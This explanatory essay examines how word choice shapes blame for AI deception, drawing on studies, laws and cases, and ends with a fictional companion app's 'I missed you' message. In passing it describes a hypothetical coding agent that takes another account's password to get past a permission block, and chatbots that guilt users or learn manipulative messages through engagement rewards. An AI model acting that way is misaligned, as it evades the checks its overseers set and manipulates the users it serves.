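The two versions differ in more than grammar. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", whereas in the instrument version the advice draws on the company's data. Only the agent version calls the recommendation an error. Any of these differences could have changed the ratings, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of making the AI the subject of the sentence.

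In further experiments reported in the doctoral dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) found that agent wording could increase the responsibility people assigned to AI systems for both good and bad outcomes. It also weakened "negative agency bias", the tendency to see an agent behind bad events more readily than behind good ones. Petersen takes this as a sign that readers saw the AI as an agent and not an object. In eye-tracking tests, readers who had seen agent wording more easily processed sentences that combined an AI subject with a verb normally used for living things. This result concerns automatic reading, and someone can read a sentence smoothly without believing it.

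### A larger study that found little effect

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 American participants seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. In one version, participants read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the other they read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about jobs, human control, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

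With both technologies combined, the results favoured little or no effect of wording on all three responsibility rankings and every other measure except the competence of AI as a teacher, where they were inconclusive.

A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one reading session can change some opinions. But even these articles had little or no effect on how people ranked users and developers. Those rankings may be hard to change in one session, whatever people read.

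Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general articles and then asked about separate incidents, which they described in the same words to everyone. In the Dr. A.I. experiment, Petersen and Almor changed the description of the incident itself. Wording could therefore affect blame in a particular story without changing anyone's general opinion of AI. Hou and colleagues add that small effects might build up over years of reading, which neither experiment tested.

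### Whom people name as the deceiver

The robot is the grammatical subject of the key sentences in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 study with 498 participants. Each participant read one of three stories, one for each of Danaher's types of robotic deception. They rated how deceptive the robot was and how much they approved of its behaviour, then explained whether they thought anyone else had been deceptive.

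| Story | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) | Named no one besides the robot | Others named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | 62.4 | 22.7 | 132 | Programmer or developer 36; family or whoever provided the robot 4 |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records a guest | 78.3 | −74.6 | 32 | Owner or manager 111; programmer or creator 16; others 2 |
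| A robot in a shop says that carrying a couch will leave it sore | 60.4 | −39.3 | 123 | Programmer or creator 21; co-workers 17; manager 4; researchers 1 |

In their answers about the robot's secret recording, participants named the owner or manager about seven times as often as the programmer. In the terms used for conversational systems, most of them named the deployer rather than the developer. This does not fit the claim in the paper's summary that people see the recording as coming more from the designers than from the robot.

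One explanation is that the owner of a rental has an obvious motive to film guests, and several participants justified the recording as protection against robberies. It is less obvious who benefits from the shop robot's complaint. Participants were told that researchers had introduced the robot to see how workers adjusted to it, but only one participant named the researchers as deceivers.

In the story about soreness, about 75% of participants named no one besides the robot. This doesn't mean 75% blamed the robot alone, because only 92 of the 166 people who read the story answered "yes" when asked whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive. Some of the others may have thought that nobody deceived anyone. The words "anyone else" in the open question also implied that the robot had deceived somebody.

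*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that, in the story about soreness, 62% of participants who thought the robot was programmed still named no deceiver other than the robot. The study can't show whether the wording caused this, because everyone who read a given story read the same wording. A useful follow-up would give some participants a sentence such as "The developer programmed the robot to complain of soreness" and compare the answers.

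### What changes when another party enters the story

A writer also affects blame by choosing which parties to mention. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments about an AI system and a person who together cause bank accounts to be hacked. Participants in the UK and US rated each party from 0 to 100 on causal responsibility, blame and whether it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

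In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's causal responsibility at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. Carro and Lagnado then varied who chose the crime and, in another experiment, swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human tells an AI to hack bank accounts, and it does | 86.7 | 47.4 |
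| A human tells an AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| An AI tells a human to hack bank accounts, and the human does | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| An AI tells a human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 93.8 | 25.3 |

People blamed whoever chose the crime, but they also blamed humans more than AI systems for the same conduct. When the AI chose its goal as well as the method, its blame score stayed about the same, at 73.2. If a writer reports that the AI "chose" an action, readers will probably use that claim when they assign blame, so it needs evidence.

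Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have predicted the hacking, and the user had asked only for money. Participants thought the developer and the AI had caused the harm about equally. Mentioning the developer lowered ratings of the user but left ratings of the AI largely unchanged. In the other version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found the danger in testing but released the system anyway. Participants blamed the user more than the developer but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm.

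The last experiment comes closest to testing wording. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description reduced the user's average blame from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user's instruction was the same. The comparison is between separate groups of participants, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment with random assignment. It is still a reason for writers to be careful with technical detail, which can make the people in a story seem less important.

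These stories are about theft, and the scores are opinions about fictional events, so the scores don't show who would be liable in court or how readers would judge a misleading chatbot.

### Humanlike verbs in research papers

Researchers use humanlike wording too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured it in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Their method removes the word for the system from a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the space. The score is:

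log [P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it")]

If the probabilities were 6% for "he" or "she" and 3% for "it", the score would be log 2, or about 0.7. A sentence that scores above zero counts as anthropomorphic, and so does any abstract that contains one. By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

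The score shows that a sentence resembles sentences about people, but not that it is false or misleads anyone. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to consider other approaches alongside humanlike ideas, which have helped to produce useful methods such as prompting a model to work step by step.

"Reasoning" is the most disputed of these words. Many models generate a long passage of text before their answer, and companies call it "reasoning" or "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that these names give users false confidence in the answer.

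Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the working of a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check each step. They then trained other models on examples in which the working belonged to a different maze. Models trained entirely on mismatched working still found paths with high accuracy, and accuracy fell only when the training mixed correct and mismatched working. The text before the answer can therefore help a model even when it is not a valid route to the solution. In a separate study, showing people this kind of text, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

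The maze models were small and specialised, so they don't show that the reasoning text of a large commercial model is always meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but say that users cannot rely on this. The models Cooney and colleagues trained acted on beliefs stated in their reasoning text, so such text can sometimes be informative about behaviour.

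Writers can resolve part of the dispute by separating two claims. "The model solved a new problem in several steps" describes an ability that a tester can check. "This text shows how the model reached its answer" describes a relation between the text and the answer, and needs its own evidence. "The model's reasoning" can mean either, so a neutral phrase such as "the text generated before the answer" is better when nobody has tested that relation.

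Technical words can also have an everyday meaning that suggests more than the technical one. Language Log reprinted the abstract of a 2026 paper by LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, who call this "strategic polysemy" and include "agent" and "hallucination" among their examples. A company can advertise an "agent" to customers who imagine a capable employee, then tell critics that the word only means software that selects actions.

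### "AI decides" in law and policy

Legislators sometimes write that an AI system "makes" a decision. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that this wording confuses producing an output with deciding to act on it. A program may score an application, but people chose the data and the threshold, and an institution made the score count. Brookings recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for the system, and "decide" only for human or institutional acts with legal or material consequences. A law should also name the organisations involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", it could specify which contractor deploys a face-matching program, who developed it and what threshold it uses.

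This is good advice for assigning duties, because a legislator can require a contractor to test a program. But it can produce a misleading account of a particular case. Suppose a benefits office lets software reject claims automatically. "The office decided to reject her claim" identifies the responsible institution but suggests that an official considered the claim, when her complaint may be that no human made the decision.

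### Rewriting a sentence

A writer can check a sentence about a chatbot in four steps.

1. Replace any verb that assumes a mental state with one that reports an event. "Sent", "recommended" and "deleted" can be checked against a log, but "wanted" and "cared" can't.
2. Add the people whose actions mattered, such as those who trained, released or instructed the system, or knew of the behaviour and kept it.
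3. Describe what the system can do as strongly as the evidence allows, and no more.
4. Where the evidence runs out, say what nobody has established.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, similarly recommend asking who is using the model and for what purpose. They object to phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students", which put the system "in the driver's seat". "Students use ChatGPT to check their essays" is a clear improvement.

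Their question works badly when the system does harm, because it makes the user the one who acts. "Patients used Dr. A.I. to obtain a dangerous cure" is grammatical but unfairly blames the patients. X's response to the Grok images also focused on what users had requested, not on why the chatbot complied. A writer needs to ask who built the system and who could have changed it, as well as who was using it.

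The table applies the steps to six sentences. Apart from the Grok case, the examples are invented or come from the Dr. A.I. story.

| Before | After | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok apologised for the images. | Grok generated an apology after a user asked for one. xAI had not commented. | The user's request and a check for company statements |
| The chatbot cares about unhappy customers. | The company instructed the chatbot to express sympathy, and it does so in most replies to complaints. | The system prompt and a count of replies |
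| Dr. A.I. made an error. | Health A.I. released a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure. | The release record and the chat log |
| AI rejected her benefit claim. | The benefits office let its software reject her claim, and no official reviewed it. | The office's procedure and the case file |
| Customers were shown a false deadline. | The shop's chatbot sent customers a false deadline, and the manager left it running after learning of the problem. | Chat logs and dated messages to the manager |
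| The model emitted a likely sequence of commands, and files were lost. | The coding agent deleted the files to free disk space, using permissions that the company had given it. | The command log and a test with plenty of free space |

The test in the last row checks the words "to free disk space". If the agent also deletes files when there is plenty of space, the writer should report only that it deleted them.

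### When careful wording hides something

The last two rows begin with sentences that contain nothing humanlike. A writer trying to avoid anthropomorphism can easily produce such sentences, because the passive voice removes the chatbot as the subject without putting a person in its place. "Customers were shown a false deadline" leaves out the chatbot, the developer and the manager. Even in the instrument version of the Dr. A.I. story, the sentence about the dangerous recommendation mentions Dr. A.I. but leaves out Health A.I., so the reader has to remember from an earlier sentence who made the chatbot.

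A writer who doesn't know who acted can say so in an active sentence, such as "The shop has not said who wrote the chatbot's instructions." Readers then learn what is missing and who could supply it.

Mechanical wording can hide what a system can do. Hou and colleagues changed "behave in ways" to "exhibit patterns" in one of their texts, which loses little in a general article. In an accident report, a similar change could remove the most important fact. Suppose a coding agent finds that it lacks permission to delete a file, searches for another account's password and uses that account to delete it. "The model generated text that triggered a deletion" is true, but a security engineer reading it would not learn that the agent had got around a permission block.

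Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" suits such a program. "The agent searched for another password after the system refused its request" describes what the program did without implying resentment or guilt. An incident report should also name whoever stored the password where the agent could find it.

A headline can put the company first even when it has little room for a full description. Ars Technica's headline about the Grok images began with "xAI silent", although the article's opening sentence said that Grok had "admitted" to generating them.

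## Who counts as the deceiver in law and company policy

Laws about misleading software put duties on companies, even where the wording describes the system as the deceiver, because a court can't make a chatbot pay damages. Most of these laws also apply without proof that anyone at the company meant to mislead.

### The American consumer test

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a company acts deceptively if three conditions hold:

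1. It makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, which, as the FTC (2016) restated it, means that it would likely affect consumers' conduct or decisions about the product.

The FTC's test for deception doesn't require intent, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it meant well. A practice only has to be likely to mislead, which means the FTC doesn't need to find anyone who holds a false belief. By contrast, even philosophical definitions based on effect rather than intent require someone to be mistaken.

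Because a false impression must be material, the test is narrower than the everyday meaning of "deception". Suppose a shop's support chat shows typing dots and customers believe a person is typing. If they would have asked the same questions and bought the same things from a bot, the false impression is not material. If a clinic's chat shows the same dots, and patients describe their symptoms only because they think a nurse is reading, the false impression is probably material.

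When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group. A company that markets an app to children or the recently bereaved therefore can't rely on the argument that reasonable adults in general wouldn't take the app's "I missed you" literally.

The FTC's AI cases usually concern companies' claims about their products. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) mentions the agency's cases against DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. An advertisement for "a companion who truly cares" would fit this pattern. The message "I missed you" fits it less clearly because it comes from the product itself, though the legal term "practice" is broad enough to cover sending it to every absent user.

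The FTC has a separate test for unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefit to consumers does not outweigh the injury. This test doesn't require a false belief, so it could apply to an app that keeps people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving.

The FTC's main action on companion chatbots so far is an inquiry it opened in September 2025, when it sent its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the agency asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show who knew about a behaviour and who gained from it. The orders do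 not accuse anyone of deception, though Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* reports that experts call systems like ChatGPT "emotionally deceptive" by design.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its test much more broadly. As Techdirt describes the proposal, a developer would probably be deceiving consumers whenever it steered a model's outputs towards objectives that users don't expect, unless it disclosed this clearly. The reasoning is that companies market their models as helpful, so consumers expect maximally accurate answers. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* shows that the FTC was targeting one practice in particular, as it warned companies against altering outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states.

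In a Techdirt commentary, Keith Fentonmiller objects that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer. That omission alone does not defeat the proposal, because the test requires only that a practice be likely to mislead. But the FTC would need evidence of what people expect from a chatbot, and expectations differ between products. People want accuracy when they ask for a tax deadline but may not when they ask a companion app for comfort. Fentonmiller also argues that steering a model is a form of editing, which the US Constitution protects as free speech.

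If the FTC applied its reasoning consistently, that reasoning would also cover flattery. A developer who trained a model to praise weak essays without disclosing this would have steered the model away from accuracy.

### The European Union: "the objective, or the effect"

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two rules on deception. Article 5 prohibits companies from marketing, launching or using a system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover,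 whichever is higher.

Article 5 describes the system as deploying the deceptive techniques, but the company breaks the law by putting that system on the market or using it. The Act therefore describes the system as deceptive while keeping the people behind it responsible.

The article is less clear about intent. The phrase "or the effect" seems to make intent unnecessary, but the word "purposefully" seems to require it. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended significant harm, but that leaves open whether it must have chosen the technique on purpose. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that the prohibition can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company could still argue that nobody "purposefully" chose what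 its model learned.

An isolated "I missed you" would probably not meet these conditions because it seldom leads to significant harm. A stronger case would be a companion app, trained to prolong conversations, that starts telling users it understands them better than their doctors do. If a user then gives up treatment, the app has affected a serious decision, even if no one at the company foresaw it.

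The other rule, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design systems so that people know, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider is usually the developer, but an airline that launches a chatbot under its own name may count as the provider even if another company made the model.

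A provider can breach Article 50 without intending to mislead anyone and without any user forming a false belief. Displaying the notice satisfies the duty, whatever else users believe about the software.

California's SB 243 sets a similar rule for companion chatbots that could lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. The law lets people sue companies without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

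### China's rules on humanlike services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Chinese term for these services, *nirenhua*, also translates as "anthropomorphic". It describes what the provider offers rather than what users believe, so the Measures regulate what is called anthropomorphic design in conversational systems.

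The rules apply to services for the public in China that simulate a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt as long as they don't involve such interaction. A companion app that sends "I missed you" would be covered, but a parcel company's chatbot that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" would not.

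Article 8 prohibits providers from excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in a way that damages their real relationships. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their legitimate interests. Neither prohibition requires users to believe anything false, so a company could break the rules with an app whose users know it has no feelings.

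These prohibitions also do not mention the provider's intent, although a word such as "inducing" may suggest some purpose. Article 10 explicitly bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. To establish a breach, an inspector would need evidence of the company's aims, such as the measure of success it gave its engineers. Article 8 puts more weight on what happened to users.

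Other articles regulate particular features.

- **Notices:** Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must repeat the message prominently, for example in a pop-up window. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Leaving:** When a user asks to stop, the provider must end the service promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. An app that answers "goodbye" with "So soon?" could have trouble with this rule.
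- **Children:** Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. For other humanlike services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent.

China's Measures place responsibility mainly on the provider, but app stores must also check that a service has completed its safety assessment and filings before they list it. The Measures don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks it unlikely that they cover offshore companies (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

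The fines are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a breach or commits a serious one faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum doubles if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company would probably worry more about an order to stop the service.

The operators of Doubao and Qwen, two large Chinese chatbots, announced that they would withdraw their agent features on the day the Measures took effect. Xinhua's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* ("AI humanlike interaction services must not cross the red line", 2026) quotes a professor, Sang Jitao, who linked the withdrawals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned characters, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. Doubao's operator gave only "product function adjustments" as the reason.

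### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a customer could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

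The airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It decided that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

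Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it gave Moffatt misleading information without taking reasonable care and Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The claim didn't require proof that the airline wanted to mislead customers, and the tribunal didn't find that it did. It is therefore fair to say that Air Canada carelessly misled a customer, but saying that it "deceived" one goes further than the decision. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but any company that answers customers through software would struggle to argue that the reasoning doesn't apply to it.

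### A companion app as a product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, the company's founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Character.AI is an app on which users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged, among other things, that its chatbots had presented themselves as real people and as a licensed therapist.

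In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The company had argued that the characters' words were constitutionally protected speech, but she was not prepared to accept this at that early stage.

If the app is treated as a product, a court can examine its design. It can ask whether the company should have verified users' ages or prevented characters from claiming to be human, without first deciding what a character "meant". Strict product liability doesn't require an intent to cause harm. But the distinction between the app and the expressions within it is hard to apply to a language model, because a tendency to claim to be human is a matter of design and each such claim is also an expression.

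The case will not resolve that difficulty. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The judge had decided only that the claims could go forward, assuming the allegations were true, so no court has found that Character.AI was defective or that its maker deceived anyone. Mills counts five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms that ended in settlements.

Character Technologies has since entered bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on 14 October a group of 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business. They raised concerns about private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, and warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access.

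### How the legal meaning differs from the ordinary one

The table shows who is responsible under each rule or claim, and whether it requires intent.

| Rule or claim | Who is responsible | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deception test | The company that made the claim, left something out or followed the practice | No |
| EU prohibition on deceptive techniques | Whoever markets, launches or uses the system | Not an intention to harm; open to argument for the technique |
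| EU duty to disclose an AI | The provider | No |
| China's Measures | The provider, with checking duties for app stores | Not stated for dependence or manipulation; purpose matters for the prohibited service goals |
| Negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt*) | The airline, as deployer | No, carelessness is enough |
| Strict product liability (*Garcia*) | Character Technologies and others, as alleged | No |

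Lawyers also use a stricter concept of deception, so the broader one doesn't settle whether deception requires intent. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), Britain's highest court held that fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows that it is false, does not believe it or is reckless about whether it is true. This is close to Thomas Carson's looser definition of deception. The law has both concepts because consumer law has to stop misleading practices quickly, whereas a finding of fraud condemns a person's conduct.

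In consumer law, as in everyday speech, something can be "deceptive" without a deceiver. People call a calm sea deceptive without meaning that it intends to mislead. But when the verb's subject is a person or company, it usually implies knowledge, so "the company deceived its users" suggests that someone there knew the truth. A writer who means only that a practice meets the FTC's test for deception should name the test.

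The law's focus on companies doesn't prove that software can't deceive in the functional sense. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though it was the dog that bit. Courts look for a party that can pay compensation or change its conduct, and at present a chatbot can do neither in its own right.

### Honesty in the companies' own documents

The leading developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these usually treat honesty as a trait of the model. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

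An earlier version, from 2025, was more specific. By default, the assistant was not to mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The FTC is also concerned with material omissions, but its test applies to a company and doesn't depend on intention. Users could override the rule, for instance by asking for a role play, but a business building on the model could not. A shop's system prompt therefore could not authorise a sales chatbot to give customers a false deadline.

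Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should basically never tell lies, including white lies, or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The document also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, so it would cover paltering. Role play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

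The constitution also discusses Anthropic's own honesty, but mainly towards Claude. Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude and has to balance this against other needs, such as testing it in artificial scenarios. This does not create a duty to be honest with customers, who have to rely on consumer law and the company's other promises.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct focuses mainly on control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal in September 2026, reported that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements overlap with honesty, since a model that secretly evaded a rule would often have to mislead someone about it. But a model could obey every instruction to stop and still tell a user, "I missed you." Microsoft had not yet used the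 draft in training.

Describing a failure in terms of these documents can obscure the company's role. If a model misleads a customer, saying "Claude broke its honesty rules" or "ChatGPT failed to follow the Model Spec" blames the model and credits the company with having written a sensible rule. But the company also chose the training, the tests and the release date, and it may have made a misleading claim itself. If it advertises its assistant as honest while its own tests show that the assistant regularly misleads people, and customers choose the product for its honesty, the advertisement could be deceptive under the FTC's test, whether or not the model counts as a deceiver.

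## One chatbot message analysed under each description

Ruth, a fictional user, opens a companion app after seven days away, and the first line on the screen is "I missed you." The message is realistic. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that the law researcher Claire Boine received "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after she downloaded Replika.

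One company builds and runs Ruth's app. Its logs show that the app did no computing for her account during the week. Ruth believes that the app noticed her absence, which is false, and that it felt lonely, which is an open question. She renews her $15 subscription without knowing how the message got into the app.

| | The developer deceives | The system deceives | The user is under an illusion | The user anthropomorphises |
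|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The company | The app | No one | Ruth |
| **What the wrong is** | Causing a false belief on purpose | Producing false beliefs that serve an outcome, such as renewals | None stated | None, or a mistake by Ruth |
| **Who owes what to whom** | The company owes Ruth the truth, and her money back if the belief made her pay | The company owes users a safer app | Whoever controls the app owes users a less misleading one | Ruth should check her belief before acting on it; the company owes her the facts to do so |
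| **Remedy** | Remove the message, correct the belief, refund or penalise | Test, retrain or withdraw the app | Change the message or explain it | Teach users |
| **What it hides** | Differences between people at the company, and between users | Who chose what to reward | Who created the appearance, and why | Who put the message there |

Ruth's claim against the company is strongest under the description "the developer deceives". Removing the message from the next version would not correct her false belief, so the company should also tell the users who received the message that it was misleading. But this description treats the company as a single person. A writer may have drafted the line as a pleasantry, and a manager may have kept it because users believed it. If so, only the manager meant to deceive. The description also doesn't fit the case of a user who read the same message and didn't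 believe it.

If the system deceives Ruth, she can complain only to the company, because the app can't give her a refund. The company then has to find out when the message appears and what makes it more likely. This description fits if the app tends to select this greeting because users who believe it come back, but not if a timer prints the line.

"Illusion" would suit a user who, unlike Ruth, knows the chatbot doesn't miss them but still feels missed. Scientific American reports that many Replika users found it unsettling when the app told them it was lonely and missed them, and some felt guilty that they couldn't give it enough attention. An explanation would tell users nothing new if they already know the chatbot doesn't miss them, so the company should change the message instead.

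"Ruth anthropomorphises the app" is true, since she attributes loneliness to it, and she does have choices. If she cancelled dinner with a friend so that the app wouldn't be lonely, she would owe the friend an apology whatever the company had done. As a complete account, though, the description is too favourable to the company. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of companion users, concludes that platforms profit from emotional engagement while pushing responsibility for harm back onto users.

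### A test that raised returns from 40% to 46%

Suppose the company showed "Welcome back" to 10,000 returning users and "I missed you" to another 10,000. The next day, 40% of the first group and 46% of the second opened the app again, a difference of 600 people. A gap that large between groups of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the company kept "I missed you".

The message is now plainly deliberate, and the company has a commercial reason for it. But the test doesn't show why people came back. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent six popular companion apps 1,200 goodbyes, written by a language model in the style of a user. Roughly four in ten replies used tactics such as guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the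 goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger at the pressure, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase.

Those results concern users who are leaving, not returning, but "I missed you" might also work through guilt alone. If so, the company would be manipulating its users rather than deceiving them.

The company could test whether the false belief brings users back by trying a third version that adds "This greeting is automatic. The app does not run between your visits." If 46% of users still return, the belief probably isn't the reason. If only 40% return, the belief may be the reason, but the explanation might also have made the greeting less pleasant, so the company would need to ask users what they had believed. If the company learned that users came back because they thought the app had noticed their absence, and removed the explanation to preserve that belief, "the developer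 deceives" would be the right description.

### When nobody chose the message

Now suppose the message arose in training and nobody at the company noticed. The company can't have intended a belief that it didn't know its app was causing, so "the developer deceives" is wrong. Whether the system deceives depends on how the model learned the message. If the company rewarded return visits, and the model learned to send the message to users who would believe it, then the system deceives in the functional sense. If the model picked up a common phrase from human text, the evidence supports only "the app misled Ruth".

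The company may still have been careless. A firm that sells companionship should expect its model to produce affectionate messages, and it could have looked for them by reading a sample of greetings before release.

If staff noticed the message and left it in place, when they noticed matters. Suppose a manager learned on 1 March that users took the line literally. If Ruth received it on 20 February, the company misled her through carelessness at most. But it knowingly let the app mislead everyone who received the line after 1 March. It also owed Ruth a correction from that date, because it knew that users like her might hold a false belief.

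Users often suspect that a company knew what its chatbot allowed. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, who had seen the app's resistance weaken over time, found it hard to believe that developers were entirely unaware of what their models allowed. This is a reasonable ground for investigating, but it doesn't show who knew what. A dated bug report would be better evidence of knowledge, and a reply telling staff to keep the message because it sold subscriptions would be evidence of intent.

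### A requested partner and a twelve-year-old

If Ruth asked for a fictional partner who longs for her, "I missed you" is a line in a story she requested. If she knows the character's longing is pretend, she isn't deceived or anthropomorphising, so "role play" is more accurate than any of the four descriptions. Her request wouldn't excuse a company that designed the character to express the most longing on the day her subscription expires.

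Responsibility for the character's other lines is harder to settle. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role play with chatbots, found that users disagree about whom to hold responsible for a chatbot's output. Responsibility could be divided by what each party controlled, so that Ruth is responsible for the premise she wrote, and the company is responsible for the limits it sets and for how its model develops the premise.

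A twelve-year-old's request for a fictional partner excuses the company much less than an adult's would. Bhat and Long cite research in which children attributed feelings and relationships to AI systems even when they recognised the systems as "just a machine". It is accurate to say the child anthropomorphises the app, but unfair to suggest that the child is at fault. The company owes the child more care and the parents enough information to supervise.

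Whether a company is deceptive or careless depends on what it knew and wanted, not on the user's age alone. But a company can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out who its users are. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) quotes a developer who had read many users' chats on a companion platform and described most of them as "romantic/sexual roleplays". He said the users tended to be young, yet the platform collected no data on age. A developer in that position may not know that any particular user is twelve, but has good reason to check.

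### Responsibility gaps

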